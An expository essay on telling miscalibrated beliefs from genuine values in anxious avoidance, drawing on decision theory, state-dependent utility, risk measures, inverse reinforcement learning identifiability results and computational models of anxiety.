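# Separating miscalibrated beliefs from genuine values in anxious behavior

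## Why one act of avoidance has several explanations

The American Psychiatric Association's *What are anxiety disorders* describes anxiety as the anticipation of a future threat and fear as the response to a present one. Both help keep people safe. In an anxiety disorder, these feelings are excessive, persistent and disruptive to ordinary life. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Anxiety disorders* (2025) estimates that 359 million people had such a disorder in 2021, and that only about one in four of those who need treatment receives any. Most people with an anxiety disorder avoid the situations that make them anxious, either by doing something, such as leaving a crowded room, or by not doing something, such as never booking a flight. A person with a phobia has an intense fear of a particular thing or situation, such as spiders, heights or flying, and either avoids it or endures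 it with great distress.

Other people can see what someone avoids but not why. One person who never flies may believe that planes crash often. Another may have the odds right but dread a crash far more than most passengers do. A third may hardly worry about crashing but know from experience that the flight will mean six hours of terror. All three take the train, so their travel records look alike.

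### Beliefs, values and calibration

On the standard view, a person's beliefs and their desires or values together determine what they choose, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that philosophers dispute this. A belief here is the probability a person gives to an outcome, or to an action having a certain effect. A value is how good or bad an outcome is for that person, regardless of how likely it is. Modellers call this "reward" or "utility". On the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's account of utility, a person may rank one outcome above another because it is fair or honourable, even if they know it will leave them less happy.

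Beliefs can be wrong in a way that values cannot. If Mary thinks a coin is fair but it lands heads 30% of the time, she can discover her mistake by counting the results of many flips. A person is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen, so that, for example, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance occur. Miscalibrated beliefs differ systematically from these frequencies. One bad day is little evidence either way about calibration, because a harm with a one-in-a-thousand chance does sometimes happen.

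Decision theorists calculate the expected utility of an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For a picnic, that means weighting the misery of getting wet by the chance of rain. A large expected loss can come from a likely harm or from a terrible one, so avoidance alone doesn't show which one a person is responding to.

### One outing, four explanations

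Suppose an outing is worth 15 units to someone on an arbitrary scale, staying at home is worth zero, and they might be harmed if they go. They stay at home. At least three different calculations would lead to that choice.

| Case | Probability the person gives to harm | Cost of the harm | Distress of going | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exaggerated danger | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 2. Unusually high cost | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
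| 3. Foreseen distress | 0.001 | 100 | 19.9 | 0.1 + 19.9 = 20 |

In every row, going out has a net value of 15 − 20 = −5, so staying home is the better choice. Making the outing more attractive does not help distinguish the three people, because they all stay home if it is worth 19 units and all go if it is worth 21.

The third person knows the true probability of the harm, one in a thousand. If the first person faces the same danger, they overestimate the probability by a factor of 200. The second person's avoidance comes purely from an unusual value only if they really are harmed on one outing in fifty. Perhaps they have brittle bones, which make a fall both more likely and far worse for them than for their neighbours. If their true probability is also one in a thousand, they have both an unusual value and a false belief, and learning the truth would cut their expected loss from 20 to 1,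 so they would go out. At a probability of one in a thousand, someone with no false belief would have an expected loss of 20 only if the harm itself were a loss of 20,000.

The fourth explanation is a Pavlovian bias, a tendency to withdraw or freeze when threatened, whatever the calculated payoff. Once an animal or person learns that a cue goes with something bad, the cue triggers the reflex. *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning* gives the example of a person who has learned to connect the sound of a horn with car accidents and may freeze on hearing a horn. These reactions are defaults that occur without anyone first learning whether they help, and they may not. In one simulation in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour*, the reflex was always to do nothing, and doing nothing always brought the electric shock.

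*Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) gives the usual formula, in which the overall value of an action is Q + πV. Q is what the person has learned to expect from the action itself, V is how good or bad the situation seems regardless of what they do, and π is the strength of the reflex. For a person who has the odds right and feels no special distress, the outing has a Q of 15 minus 0.1, or 14.9. If the street outside has a V of −39.8 and π is 0.5, the reflex contributes −19.9, the total is −5, and the person stays at home. There is some evidence that this reflex matters in anxious people. In the experiment in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, people with mood and anxiety disorders relied on it more than healthy people did, and the gap was clear under threat but not in the safe condition.

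The 19.9 in the Pavlovian case has the same effect on the arithmetic as the 19.9 in case 3, but it represents something different. In case 3 it measures unpleasantness that the person would actually experience. In the Pavlovian case it measures a push away from the door, which the person need not foresee or find unpleasant. The difference would show if all four people went on many such outings anyway. The person who exaggerates the danger and the person with the Pavlovian bias would each gain 14.9 units per outing on average. The other two are right to stay at home. The person with unusually much to lose, whose odds of one in fifty are correct, would lose 5 units per outing on average, and so would the person with the distress, for as long as the distress did not fade.

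### Where foreseen distress belongs

Case 3 is hard to classify as either a false belief or an unusual value. Clinical researchers separate the objective threat, which is the feared event itself, from the subjective threat, which is the distress a person expects to feel in the situation. The person in case 3 judges both correctly, and almost everybody would want to avoid an afternoon of terror. But an ordinary outing causes this person an unusual amount of terror. One could count the distress among their values because it is bad for them, which would make staying at home sensible, but many people would gladly be rid of such distress. One could also count it as a kind of error, because it is an alarm about a danger the person knows to be slight, but going out would still hurt as things stand. Which values count as genuine is a hard question, and this case is the main reason it arises.

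The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, required that a person with a phobia recognise the fear as excessive or unreasonable. The fifth edition dropped that requirement and requires instead that the fear be out of proportion to the actual danger, according to *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Specific Phobia Comparison* (2016) from SAMHSA, the US government's mental health services agency. The World Health Organization's current classification has a similar test, according to *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*. A phobia had to look something like case 3 under the older DSM wording, but a person wholly convinced of the danger also qualifies under the newer one. A diagnosis of phobia therefore does not establish that the patient holds a false belief.

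Case 3 also combines a belief and a value. Guaranteed distress of 19.9 affects the choice as much as a 50% chance of a panic attack with a distress of 39.8. In 1985, the psychologists Reiss and McNally included both the belief and the value in a formula for avoidance: the tendency to avoid equals expected danger, plus expected anxiety multiplied by how aversive the person finds anxiety. The first term covers cases 1 and 2, and the product covers case 3.

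Valentiner, Telch and colleagues (1996), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Claustrophobia*, tested the formula on 202 students with marked fears of enclosed spaces. Each student looked into a dark corridor, 11.4 metres long and 57 centimetres wide, and rated their concerns about suffocating and being trapped, how afraid they expected to be, and how well they thought they would cope. They then walked to the far end and stayed as long as they could, up to two minutes. The product of expected anxiety and its aversiveness helped predict who would stay the full two minutes, even after accounting for everything else the researchers had measured. This is decent evidence that people flee from fear itself as well as from what they are afraid of. The study doesn't help distinguish case 1 from case 2, because the students rated their "concern" about suffocating from 0 to 100, and a person can be very concerned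 because suffocation seems likely or because it seems dreadful.

Forecasts of distress can be miscalibrated like any other belief. In *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, 268 patients who had panic disorder with agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to escape) tended to predict more fear than they felt. If the outing would really cause the third person only 10 units of distress, their expected loss should be 10.1 and they ought to go. Case 3 would then also involve a false belief, this time about the person's own feelings.

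Most people who avoid something probably do so for a mixture of reasons. *Processes Contributing to the Maintenance of Flying Phobia* (Clark and Rock, 2016), a review of research on fear of flying, describes a small study in which people with a plain flying phobia mainly feared a crash, while people who also had panic disorder mainly feared their own panic. A larger study of 87 people found less of a contrast. Both groups worried equally about crashes and pilot error, but those with panic disorder also worried about losing control of themselves. Clark and Rock also note that many people fly repeatedly and remain very distressed. These people may still believe that flying is dangerous. Someone who puts the risk of a crash at one in a thousand on each flight would expect to survive twenty flights 98% of the time, so twenty safe landings give them little reason to change their mind.

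When several causes combine, it is also hard to tell from a successful remedy what caused the avoidance. Suppose a person gives the harm a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 200, expects 6 units of distress, and has a Pavlovian push to avoid worth 4. The total is again 20. Correcting the belief to 0.001 lowers the total to 10.2, so the person goes out, and an onlooker may conclude that the false belief was the only cause. But removing only the distress would have lowered the total to 14, and the person would have gone out then too.

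### Inferring values from behaviour

The four explanations differ only if a preference is something that explains a choice, such as a judgement that one option is better. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements of this kind. Some economists use "preference" to mean only what a person chooses or is disposed to choose, and in that sense the person at home prefers home, whatever the reason for staying.

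Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person values from what they choose or do. Companies do it when they use past clicks to decide which posts to show. For sequences of actions, the usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for rewards that would explain the observed behaviour. Part of the motive is AI safety, because an AI system has to learn people's preferences before it can act on them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) points out that people find it hard to write their preferences down.

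IRL normally describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with four parts: the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. For the outing, the states are being at home, being safely out and having come to harm. At home, the person can go or stay. Going leads to harm with some probability and to a safe outing otherwise, and each result has its own reward. An IRL program is typically given everything except the rewards, and it assumes that the person chooses more or less optimally. The model contains only the actual probabilities, so it cannot represent a false belief unless the modeller adds a second set of probabilities for what the person thinks.

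Suppose such a program is given the true probability of harm, 0.001, and observes someone turning down an outing with a known value of 15. It will infer that the harm has a value below −15,000, because only then is staying at home optimal. For the person in case 1, the real value is −100. If the program is given that value and has to infer the value of the outing, it will arrive at less than 0.1 and conclude that this person does not much care for going out. Most programs treat departures from the optimal choice as random noise, but a person with a false belief makes the same mistake every weekend. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) warn in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that when a systematic error keeps someone from an option they like, a program that allows only for random errors may infer that they never liked it. Adding beliefs to the model prevents that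 mistake but brings back the ambiguity shown in the table. Even without beliefs, many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and mathematicians have proved how far this problem extends.

If the aim is only to imitate a person, the inferred rewards need not be their real ones. A program that predicts "stays at home" will be right about all four people, whatever their reasons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this aim with understanding what a person wants, which does require their real rewards.

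Someone who wants to help these people needs to know why each one avoids the outing. The person in case 1 needs information, because once they accept the true odds, their expected loss drops to 0.1 and they will want to go. The person in case 2 already has the odds right, and a helper should respect their choice because it is correct given what they value. The person in case 3 also knows the odds, so statistics won't help. They may want help with the distress, for instance through exposure therapy, in which people gradually face what they fear. The distress need not vanish, since anything below 14.9 would make the outing worthwhile. The person with the Pavlovian bias already judges that going is better, so neither facts nor deference to their choice will help, and they may need practice at acting against the reflex. Misreading the cause can also prolong the avoidance. If an assistant takes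 the first person's false belief for a settled taste, it will stop suggesting outings, and the person will have even fewer chances to discover that the danger is small.

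## Mathematical limits on what choices reveal

Economists and computer scientists call the ambiguity in the outing example an identifiability problem. A kind of data identifies an explanation only if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other explanation. The simplest proofs that identification fails deal with people who reason perfectly, and the most general proof assumes nothing about how people reason.

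### Trading probability against value

Suppose that on some days anyone who goes out comes to harm, and the rest are safe. The person who exaggerates the danger thinks one day in five is dangerous. For them, going out is worth 15 − 100 = −85 on a dangerous day and 15 on a safe one, while staying at home is always worth 0. Let p(s) be the probability of a state s, such as "today is dangerous", and u(s, a) the value of taking action a in that state. The expected utility of a is the sum of p(s) × u(s, a) over all states.

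Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply each probability by its k(s), then divide all the results by their total, K, so that they again add up to one. Divide every utility in a state by that state's k(s). The new expected utility of action a is

Σ [k(s) p(s) / K] × [u(s, a) / k(s)] = (1/K) Σ p(s) u(s, a).

The k(s) terms cancel, leaving the old expected utility divided by K. Since K is the same for every action, the ranking of the actions and the resulting choices don't change. Setting k to 0.005 for dangerous days and about 1.249 for safe ones turns the exaggerated belief into the correct one, a chance of one in a thousand.

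| | Chance that the day is dangerous | Value of going out on a dangerous day | Value of going out on a safe day | Expected utility of going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, ordinary values | 0.2 | −85 | 15 | −17 + 12 = −5 |
| Correct belief, rescaled values | 0.001 | −17,000 | 12.01 | −17 + 12 = −5 |

A bet does not separate these two people either. A ticket that pays 1 unit of money if the day is dangerous is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the person with the false belief. For the other person, the rescaling also makes money 200 times as valuable on dangerous days, so the ticket is worth 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, and both people will pay the same price for it.

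Money can matter more in some states of the world than in others, which economists call state-dependent utility. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) uses the example of a woman whose husband is ill. Someone might offer her bets on his recovery to learn how likely she thinks it is, but the same sum may have a different value to her if she is widowed. Utility similarly depends on the state in decisions about insurance, court judgments, property and medical treatment.

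The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they choose as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility. Many people took this to mean that beliefs can be inferred from choices. But the probabilities are unique only if a given prize has the same utility in every state of the world. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this condition doesn't follow from the axioms and that no choice could test it. Infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) adds that this is so even when one description that fits the preferences gives each prize the same utility in every state, because the choices can't show that this description is the true one.

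In the example, the choices do show that the believed chance of a dangerous day, multiplied by the value of an extra unit of money on such a day, is a quarter of the same product for safe days. If money is worth the same on both, the person must believe that the chance of danger is 20%. If it is worth 250 times as much on dangerous days, they must believe the chance is about one in a thousand. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes this as a duality, in which anyone who knows how the value of money varies between states can work out the belief, and vice versa.

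Economists have tried to solve this problem. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave axioms for people whose preferences depend on which state occurs, found that the probabilities were not unique, and offered an economic argument for singling out one set. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli reports and rejects the literature's view that the problem is solvable only when a person can influence which state occurs. Such influence would help because how hard someone works to prevent a dangerous day shows how much worse they find it than a safe one, but an observer would still have to know how effective the person thinks the effort is. In other work, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that choices cannot reveal. For example, a person can say whether they would rather receive a sum of money on a dangerous day or on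 a safe one, but nobody can offer them that choice, because nobody can provide the day along with the money.

### Caution that looks like pessimism

So far both people have maximised expected utility. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a surer outcome to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. Modellers can represent this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases. A smaller α means stronger risk aversion, and at α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary average. Modellers have also used CVaR to represent worry.

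A person who judges an outing by CVaR at α = 0.25 considers only the average of the worst 25% of outcomes. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, then 5 out of 100 such outings end in catastrophe, and all 5 are among the worst 25. The person therefore acts as if the chance were 5/25, or 20%. If the true chance is 10%, they act as if it were 40%. In general, they act as if a risk p were p/α, up to a maximum of 100%. With the usual values of 15 for the outing and 100 for the harm, the ordinary average at a 5% risk is 15 − 5 = 10, which favours going, but the CVaR is 15 − 20 = −5, which favours not going.

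Someone with no risk aversion who overestimates every small risk fourfold will make the same decision as the cautious person about every such outing. This is also true of more complicated outings. If there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of a sprained ankle, the worst 25 of 100 cases contain 5 catastrophes and 10 sprains, so the cautious person acts as if the chances were 20% and 40%.

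Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this equivalence. Let P(ω) be the true probability of outcome ω and Z(ω) its value. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ ξ(ω) P(ω) Z(ω), where 0 ≤ ξ(ω) ≤ 1/α and Σ ξ(ω) P(ω) = 1.

Here ξ is a set of multipliers that distort the probabilities. No multiplier may exceed 1/α, and the distorted probabilities must still add up to one. CVaR is the lowest expected value that any permitted distortion can produce. At α = 0.25 the limit is 4, so the worst distortion raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20% and lowers the chance of a good outing from 95% to 80%. All coherent risk measures have this form, each with its own set of permitted distortions. One can therefore describe the same behaviour as caution about chance or as protection against wrong probabilities, and Rigter and colleagues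 note that earlier work had interpreted it both ways.

Unlike the rescaling of utilities, this equivalence fails for some choices. Suppose the person is staying at home anyway, and someone offers a ticket for 0.1 that pays 1 if people who go out today come to harm. A person who believes the risk is 20% values the ticket at 0.2 and buys it. A person who knows the risk is 5% and uses CVaR at α = 0.25 considers only the worst quarter of cases. The ticket loses in all of them, so they refuse it. Risk aversion gives more weight to the ticket's bad outcome, which is that no harm occurs, whereas a false belief that harm is likely raises the ticket's value. The test works only if money is worth the same to the person whether or not harm occurs, so it doesn't solve the earlier problem.

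Repeated risks can also separate miscalibrated beliefs from genuine values. Suppose an outing has two stages, each with an independent 5% chance of disaster, so the true chance of two disasters is 0.25%. Someone who overestimates each risk fourfold puts that chance at 20% × 20% = 4%. Someone with accurate beliefs who applies CVaR at α = 0.25 to the whole outing gives two disasters at most four times their true probability, or 1%.

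### Choices over time

Avoidance usually consists of many decisions, each of which affects the next. Econometricians study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, and computer scientists with inverse reinforcement learning. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions of the two are the same model. To explain why people don't always do the same thing in the same situation, econometricians assume passing changes in what a person feels like doing, while computer scientists assume that people prefer some variety. Under both assumptions, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person expects to follow.

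The logarithm of the odds between two actions therefore equals the difference between their Q values. If someone goes out on about one day in 150, the odds against going are 148 to 1, and going must have a Q that is 5 lower than staying at home. The behaviour reveals only that difference about this decision. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 22 unknown numbers in a problem with three states and two actions, of which 18 are the person's beliefs about where each action leads. The choices supply only three numbers. Some of the 18 beliefs depend on one another, because probabilities must add up to one, but there are still far more unknowns than the choices can determine.

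The usual remedy is to assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. An analyst can then estimate the beliefs from what happens, but people's choices still don't fully determine their rewards. Suppose each outing lasts one period, after which the person returns home, and that they value a reward in the next period at 90% of a reward now. Adding 10 to the reward of being out and subtracting 9 from the reward of leaving home would not change their choices, because the added 10 comes one period later and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 when they decide whether to leave. A person who hates leaving home but loves being out can therefore behave exactly like someone with milder feelings about both.

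In general, adding Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)] to the reward of each action leaves the choices unchanged, for any function Φ of the state. Here β is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example, and E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states the action may lead to. Kang also states the converse, which econometricians had proved earlier: if two sets of rewards produce the same choices under the same beliefs and discount factor, they differ only by a term of this form. So when beliefs are correct, this term is the only ambiguity in the rewards.

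An analyst can remove this ambiguity by assuming the reward of one action, known as the anchor action, in every state. For example, if the analyst assumes that staying at home always has a reward of zero, how often the person stays at home and where staying leads determine the value of each state. The log odds then give the Q-value of every other action, and subtracting the discounted future value from each Q-value leaves the immediate reward.

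Sources disagree on how harmless this is. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that it is "far from innocuous", because if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. The warning seems more important for anxiety, because staying at home may bring great relief after a fright but none on an ordinary afternoon, so there is little reason to assign it a reward of zero in both cases.

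If an analyst is wrong about a person's beliefs, the estimated rewards will be wrong too. An analyst who assumes that the person with the exaggerated belief knows the true odds will conclude that this person values avoiding the harm at 20,000 instead of 100. Some newer methods learn directly from observed sequences of events without estimating the probabilities, but they also rely on the assumption that the person's expectations are correct.

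Analysts can also infer beliefs from choices when they know the rewards. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so economists assigned a reward of 1 to winning a game and 0 to losing it, then inferred what servers believe about the effect of aiming in different directions. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. This result is encouraging, but analysts have no comparable way to know the rewards in an anxious person's daily life.

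Another approach is to observe the same person in two environments. If actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two, and the person knows this, their choices reveal their rewards up to a constant. The method can fail if the person doesn't know how the consequences differ. Suppose a city makes its streets ten times safer, but the person who exaggerates the danger doesn't notice and goes out as rarely as before. An analyst who assumes the person's beliefs are correct will now infer that they weigh the harm at 200,000, ten times the earlier figure.

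Even a person with accurate experience may be hard to predict in new circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study AI systems that know exactly what each of their actions does in the environment where they trained. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They construct two internal models of the system that agree on everything observed in training but favour opposite treatments for new patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the observations limit the system's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8. Because that range includes zero, an observer can't rule out either choice.

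This also assumes that people plan consistently. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examine people who give extra weight to the immediate present, as humans often seem to. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. If a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Someone who books flights and cancels them at the last minute might be doing the same thing, without a false belief about flying or an unusual fear of it. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, IRL cannot in general learn enough about their rewards to work out what would be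 best for them.

### When the reasoning is also unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop all assumptions about how people decide. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's errors and biases, including false beliefs. They also assume that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. The observer's task is to find the pair for which p(R) = π.

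The paper's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π and reward function R, suppose a planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. It then produces π when given R, so the behaviour places no restriction on the rewards.

Three pairs are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, because none is a sensible account of a human being.

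| Planner | Reward | The person who stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and stays at home mechanically |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do at every moment |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Would rather do anything else, and always picks what they like least |

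This ignorance could lead a helper to serve the person badly. Regret is the difference between what the best possible policy would achieve for the person and what the chosen policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives a regret of at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the helper must either send the person out or keep them in. If the helper sends them out, the person may value going at −1 and staying at 1, which gives the maximum regret of 2. If the helper keeps them in, the person may have the opposite values, and the regret is again 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, half the maximum, in either case, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The theorem doesn't imply that helpers usually do this badly, only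 that observing behaviour isn't enough to rule out such a result.

Scientists generally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference could identify the right pair of planner and reward. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Adding a little code that applies the planner to the reward turns a program for a fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a short addition to a program for the policy also produces each of the three degenerate pairs, so they are all about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

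The true account of a person is probably much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it would have to include the size of each bias in each situation, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would then select one of those pairs. This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A second problem does not depend on that conjecture. If the sign of every reward in the true pair is reversed, and the planner reverses it back before acting, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't be used to determine whether a person wants something or wants its opposite. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

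One could object that human minds don't work like these planners, because people respond to rewards and a planner that ignores them isn't really planning. Armstrong and Mindermann respond to several proposals for excluding such planners. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help, because in each degenerate pair either the planner or the reward is trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest. Measuring complexity by a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

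These replies concern complexity, while the objection is about psychology. A psychologist could insist that people try to get what they want. That would exclude the planner that ignores rewards and the one that seeks the worst outcome, but not the possibility that a person wants to do exactly what they do, because a perfectly rational person with those rewards would behave the same way. Excluding that account takes a further assumption about what people can plausibly want. The objection is right that sensible assumptions rule out the absurd cases, but those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

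For anxious avoidance, the believable explanations are a bigger problem than the absurd ones. A person could plausibly have an ordinary dislike of harm and an exaggerated belief about the danger, or an extreme dislike of harm and an accurate belief. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similarly believable example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the tens. Her call is rational under either explanation, even though they give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs.

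If Alice were a computer program, inspecting her code could show whether she estimates her chance of winning from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that works only if the parts of the program represent what their labels suggest, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

### What would separate the explanations

An observer could learn a lot about Alice by watching her play when she knows what Bob holds. Avoidance can be studied in a similar way, using *known odds*. If a person trusts a die or a computer to set the chance of harm, an analyst no longer has to guess what they believe that chance is. Known odds rule out ignorance of the facts, but the person may still distort probabilities when deciding, for example by giving small chances too much weight.

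*Varied stakes* do not separate the explanations if only the attractiveness of the outing changes, as the original example showed. Changing the chance of harm and its size separately is more informative. An analyst also needs at least one outcome whose value is known, or is the same in every state, to prevent the trade between probability and value described at the start of this section.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using *measured expectations*, which they get by asking people how likely they think the harm is and how distressed they expect to be. These answers are evidence beyond choice, which Baccelli thinks a complete solution requires. How useful they are depends on whether people answer honestly and act on the beliefs they report.

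With these tools, each explanation predicts a different change in behaviour. The table shows how the people who stay at home respond to each of four changes, made one at a time. It adds a fifth person, who knows that the risk is one in a thousand but is so risk-averse that they consider only the worst 0.5% of cases and therefore act as if the risk were 20%.

| Why the person stays at home | A trusted device sets the risk of harm at 2% | The person knows that harm is impossible | A drug removes the distress and nothing else | The person makes a binding choice in advance, away from the street |
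|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated danger | Goes | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Unusually high cost | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Foreseen distress | Stays | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Pavlovian bias | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Extreme risk aversion | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |

Learning that the risk is 2% reassures only the person who thought it was 20%. Removing the danger also persuades the person for whom the harm would be unusually bad, but it leaves in place the terror a person expects to feel and the Pavlovian reflex. Choosing in advance helps the person with the Pavlovian bias because the cue that triggers the reflex is absent when they decide.

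The rows for high cost and extreme risk aversion are identical, but varying the stakes can distinguish the two. The person with the high cost would pay up to 20 units to escape a 2% risk of harm and up to 1,000 to escape certain harm. The extremely risk-averse person would pay up to 100 in both cases, because at a 2% risk the worst 0.5% of cases all end in harm.

Reading the table this way still requires *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about rewards and rationality that no observation can supply. Their theorem applies to the table too, because a policy covers every situation, including those with trusted devices and drugs. An analyst has to assume, for example, that a person's values stay the same from one column to the next, which most people would readily grant. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that humans must share many such assumptions, since people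 often agree about when someone else is being irrational. But this agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A helper may have to act while several explanations still fit a person's behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that most existing methods arbitrarily choose one of the fitting reward functions and treat it as the true one. It proposes choosing the action whose worst result across all the fitting reward functions is least bad. The same rule can cover uncertainty about beliefs. Suppose a helper knows that a person either exaggerates a risk of one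 in a thousand or correctly fears a serious harm with a risk of one in fifty. Leaving them alone could lose 14.9 units, and pressing them to go could lose 5. Telling them the true odds and letting them decide loses nothing in either case. But if the person may instead have a Pavlovian bias, telling them the odds won't get them to go, and the worst case for that option becomes a loss of 14.9. The rule then favours pressing them to go, unless the helper also counts the harm of overriding someone who may have good reason to stay at home.

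## Computational models of anxious avoidance

Behaviour alone can't show why a person avoids something, so researchers propose a mechanism and check whether it makes a simulated person act anxiously. They usually write the mechanism as a reinforcement learning model, a program that estimates how good each action is in each situation and then picks one. To build most of these models, researchers take a program that chooses well and change one part of it: what the simulated person believes, what they value, how they treat risk, or how strongly a reflex affects their choices.

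### Expecting to fail later

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, put the abnormality in a belief. They begin with a fact about planning: if a person can avoid a danger later, it gives them little reason to avoid anything now. Cars kill pedestrians, but someone who will obey the traffic signals is hardly any safer indoors. The standard formula for the value of an action a in a state s reflects this:

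Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The "max" means the person expects to take the best action available in s′, so opportunities raise the value of earlier states, but avoidable dangers don't lower it.

Zorowitz and colleagues replace the maximum with a mixture of the best and the worst next action:

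Q_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [w max Q_w(s′, a′) + (1 − w) min Q_w(s′, a′)]

This is the standard formula when w = 1, and when w = 0 the person expects to always take the worst available action. For values in between, they act as if they had a 1 − w chance of taking the worst action at every later step.

Suppose someone walks from their doorstep to the pavement and then to the kerb, where they could step in front of a car, which is worth −100. At each point they can also turn back, which is worth 0. Leaving home brings an immediate 15 units of pleasure, and there is no discounting. At w = 0.5, the best and worst actions count equally, so being at the kerb is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50. The worst action on the pavement is to walk on to the kerb, so being on the pavement is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−50) = −25. By the same calculation, being on the doorstep is worth −12.5.

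| Weight w | Kerb | Pavement | Doorstep | Leaving home (15 + doorstep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −25 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | −60 | −36 | −21.6 | −6.6 |

Each step away from the road multiplies the fear by 1 − w. At w = 0.5 the person still goes out, but at 0.4 they stay at home, three steps away from any car. Their belief is false, because at the kerb they would compare 0 with −100 and wait, but they will not discover this if they never reach it.

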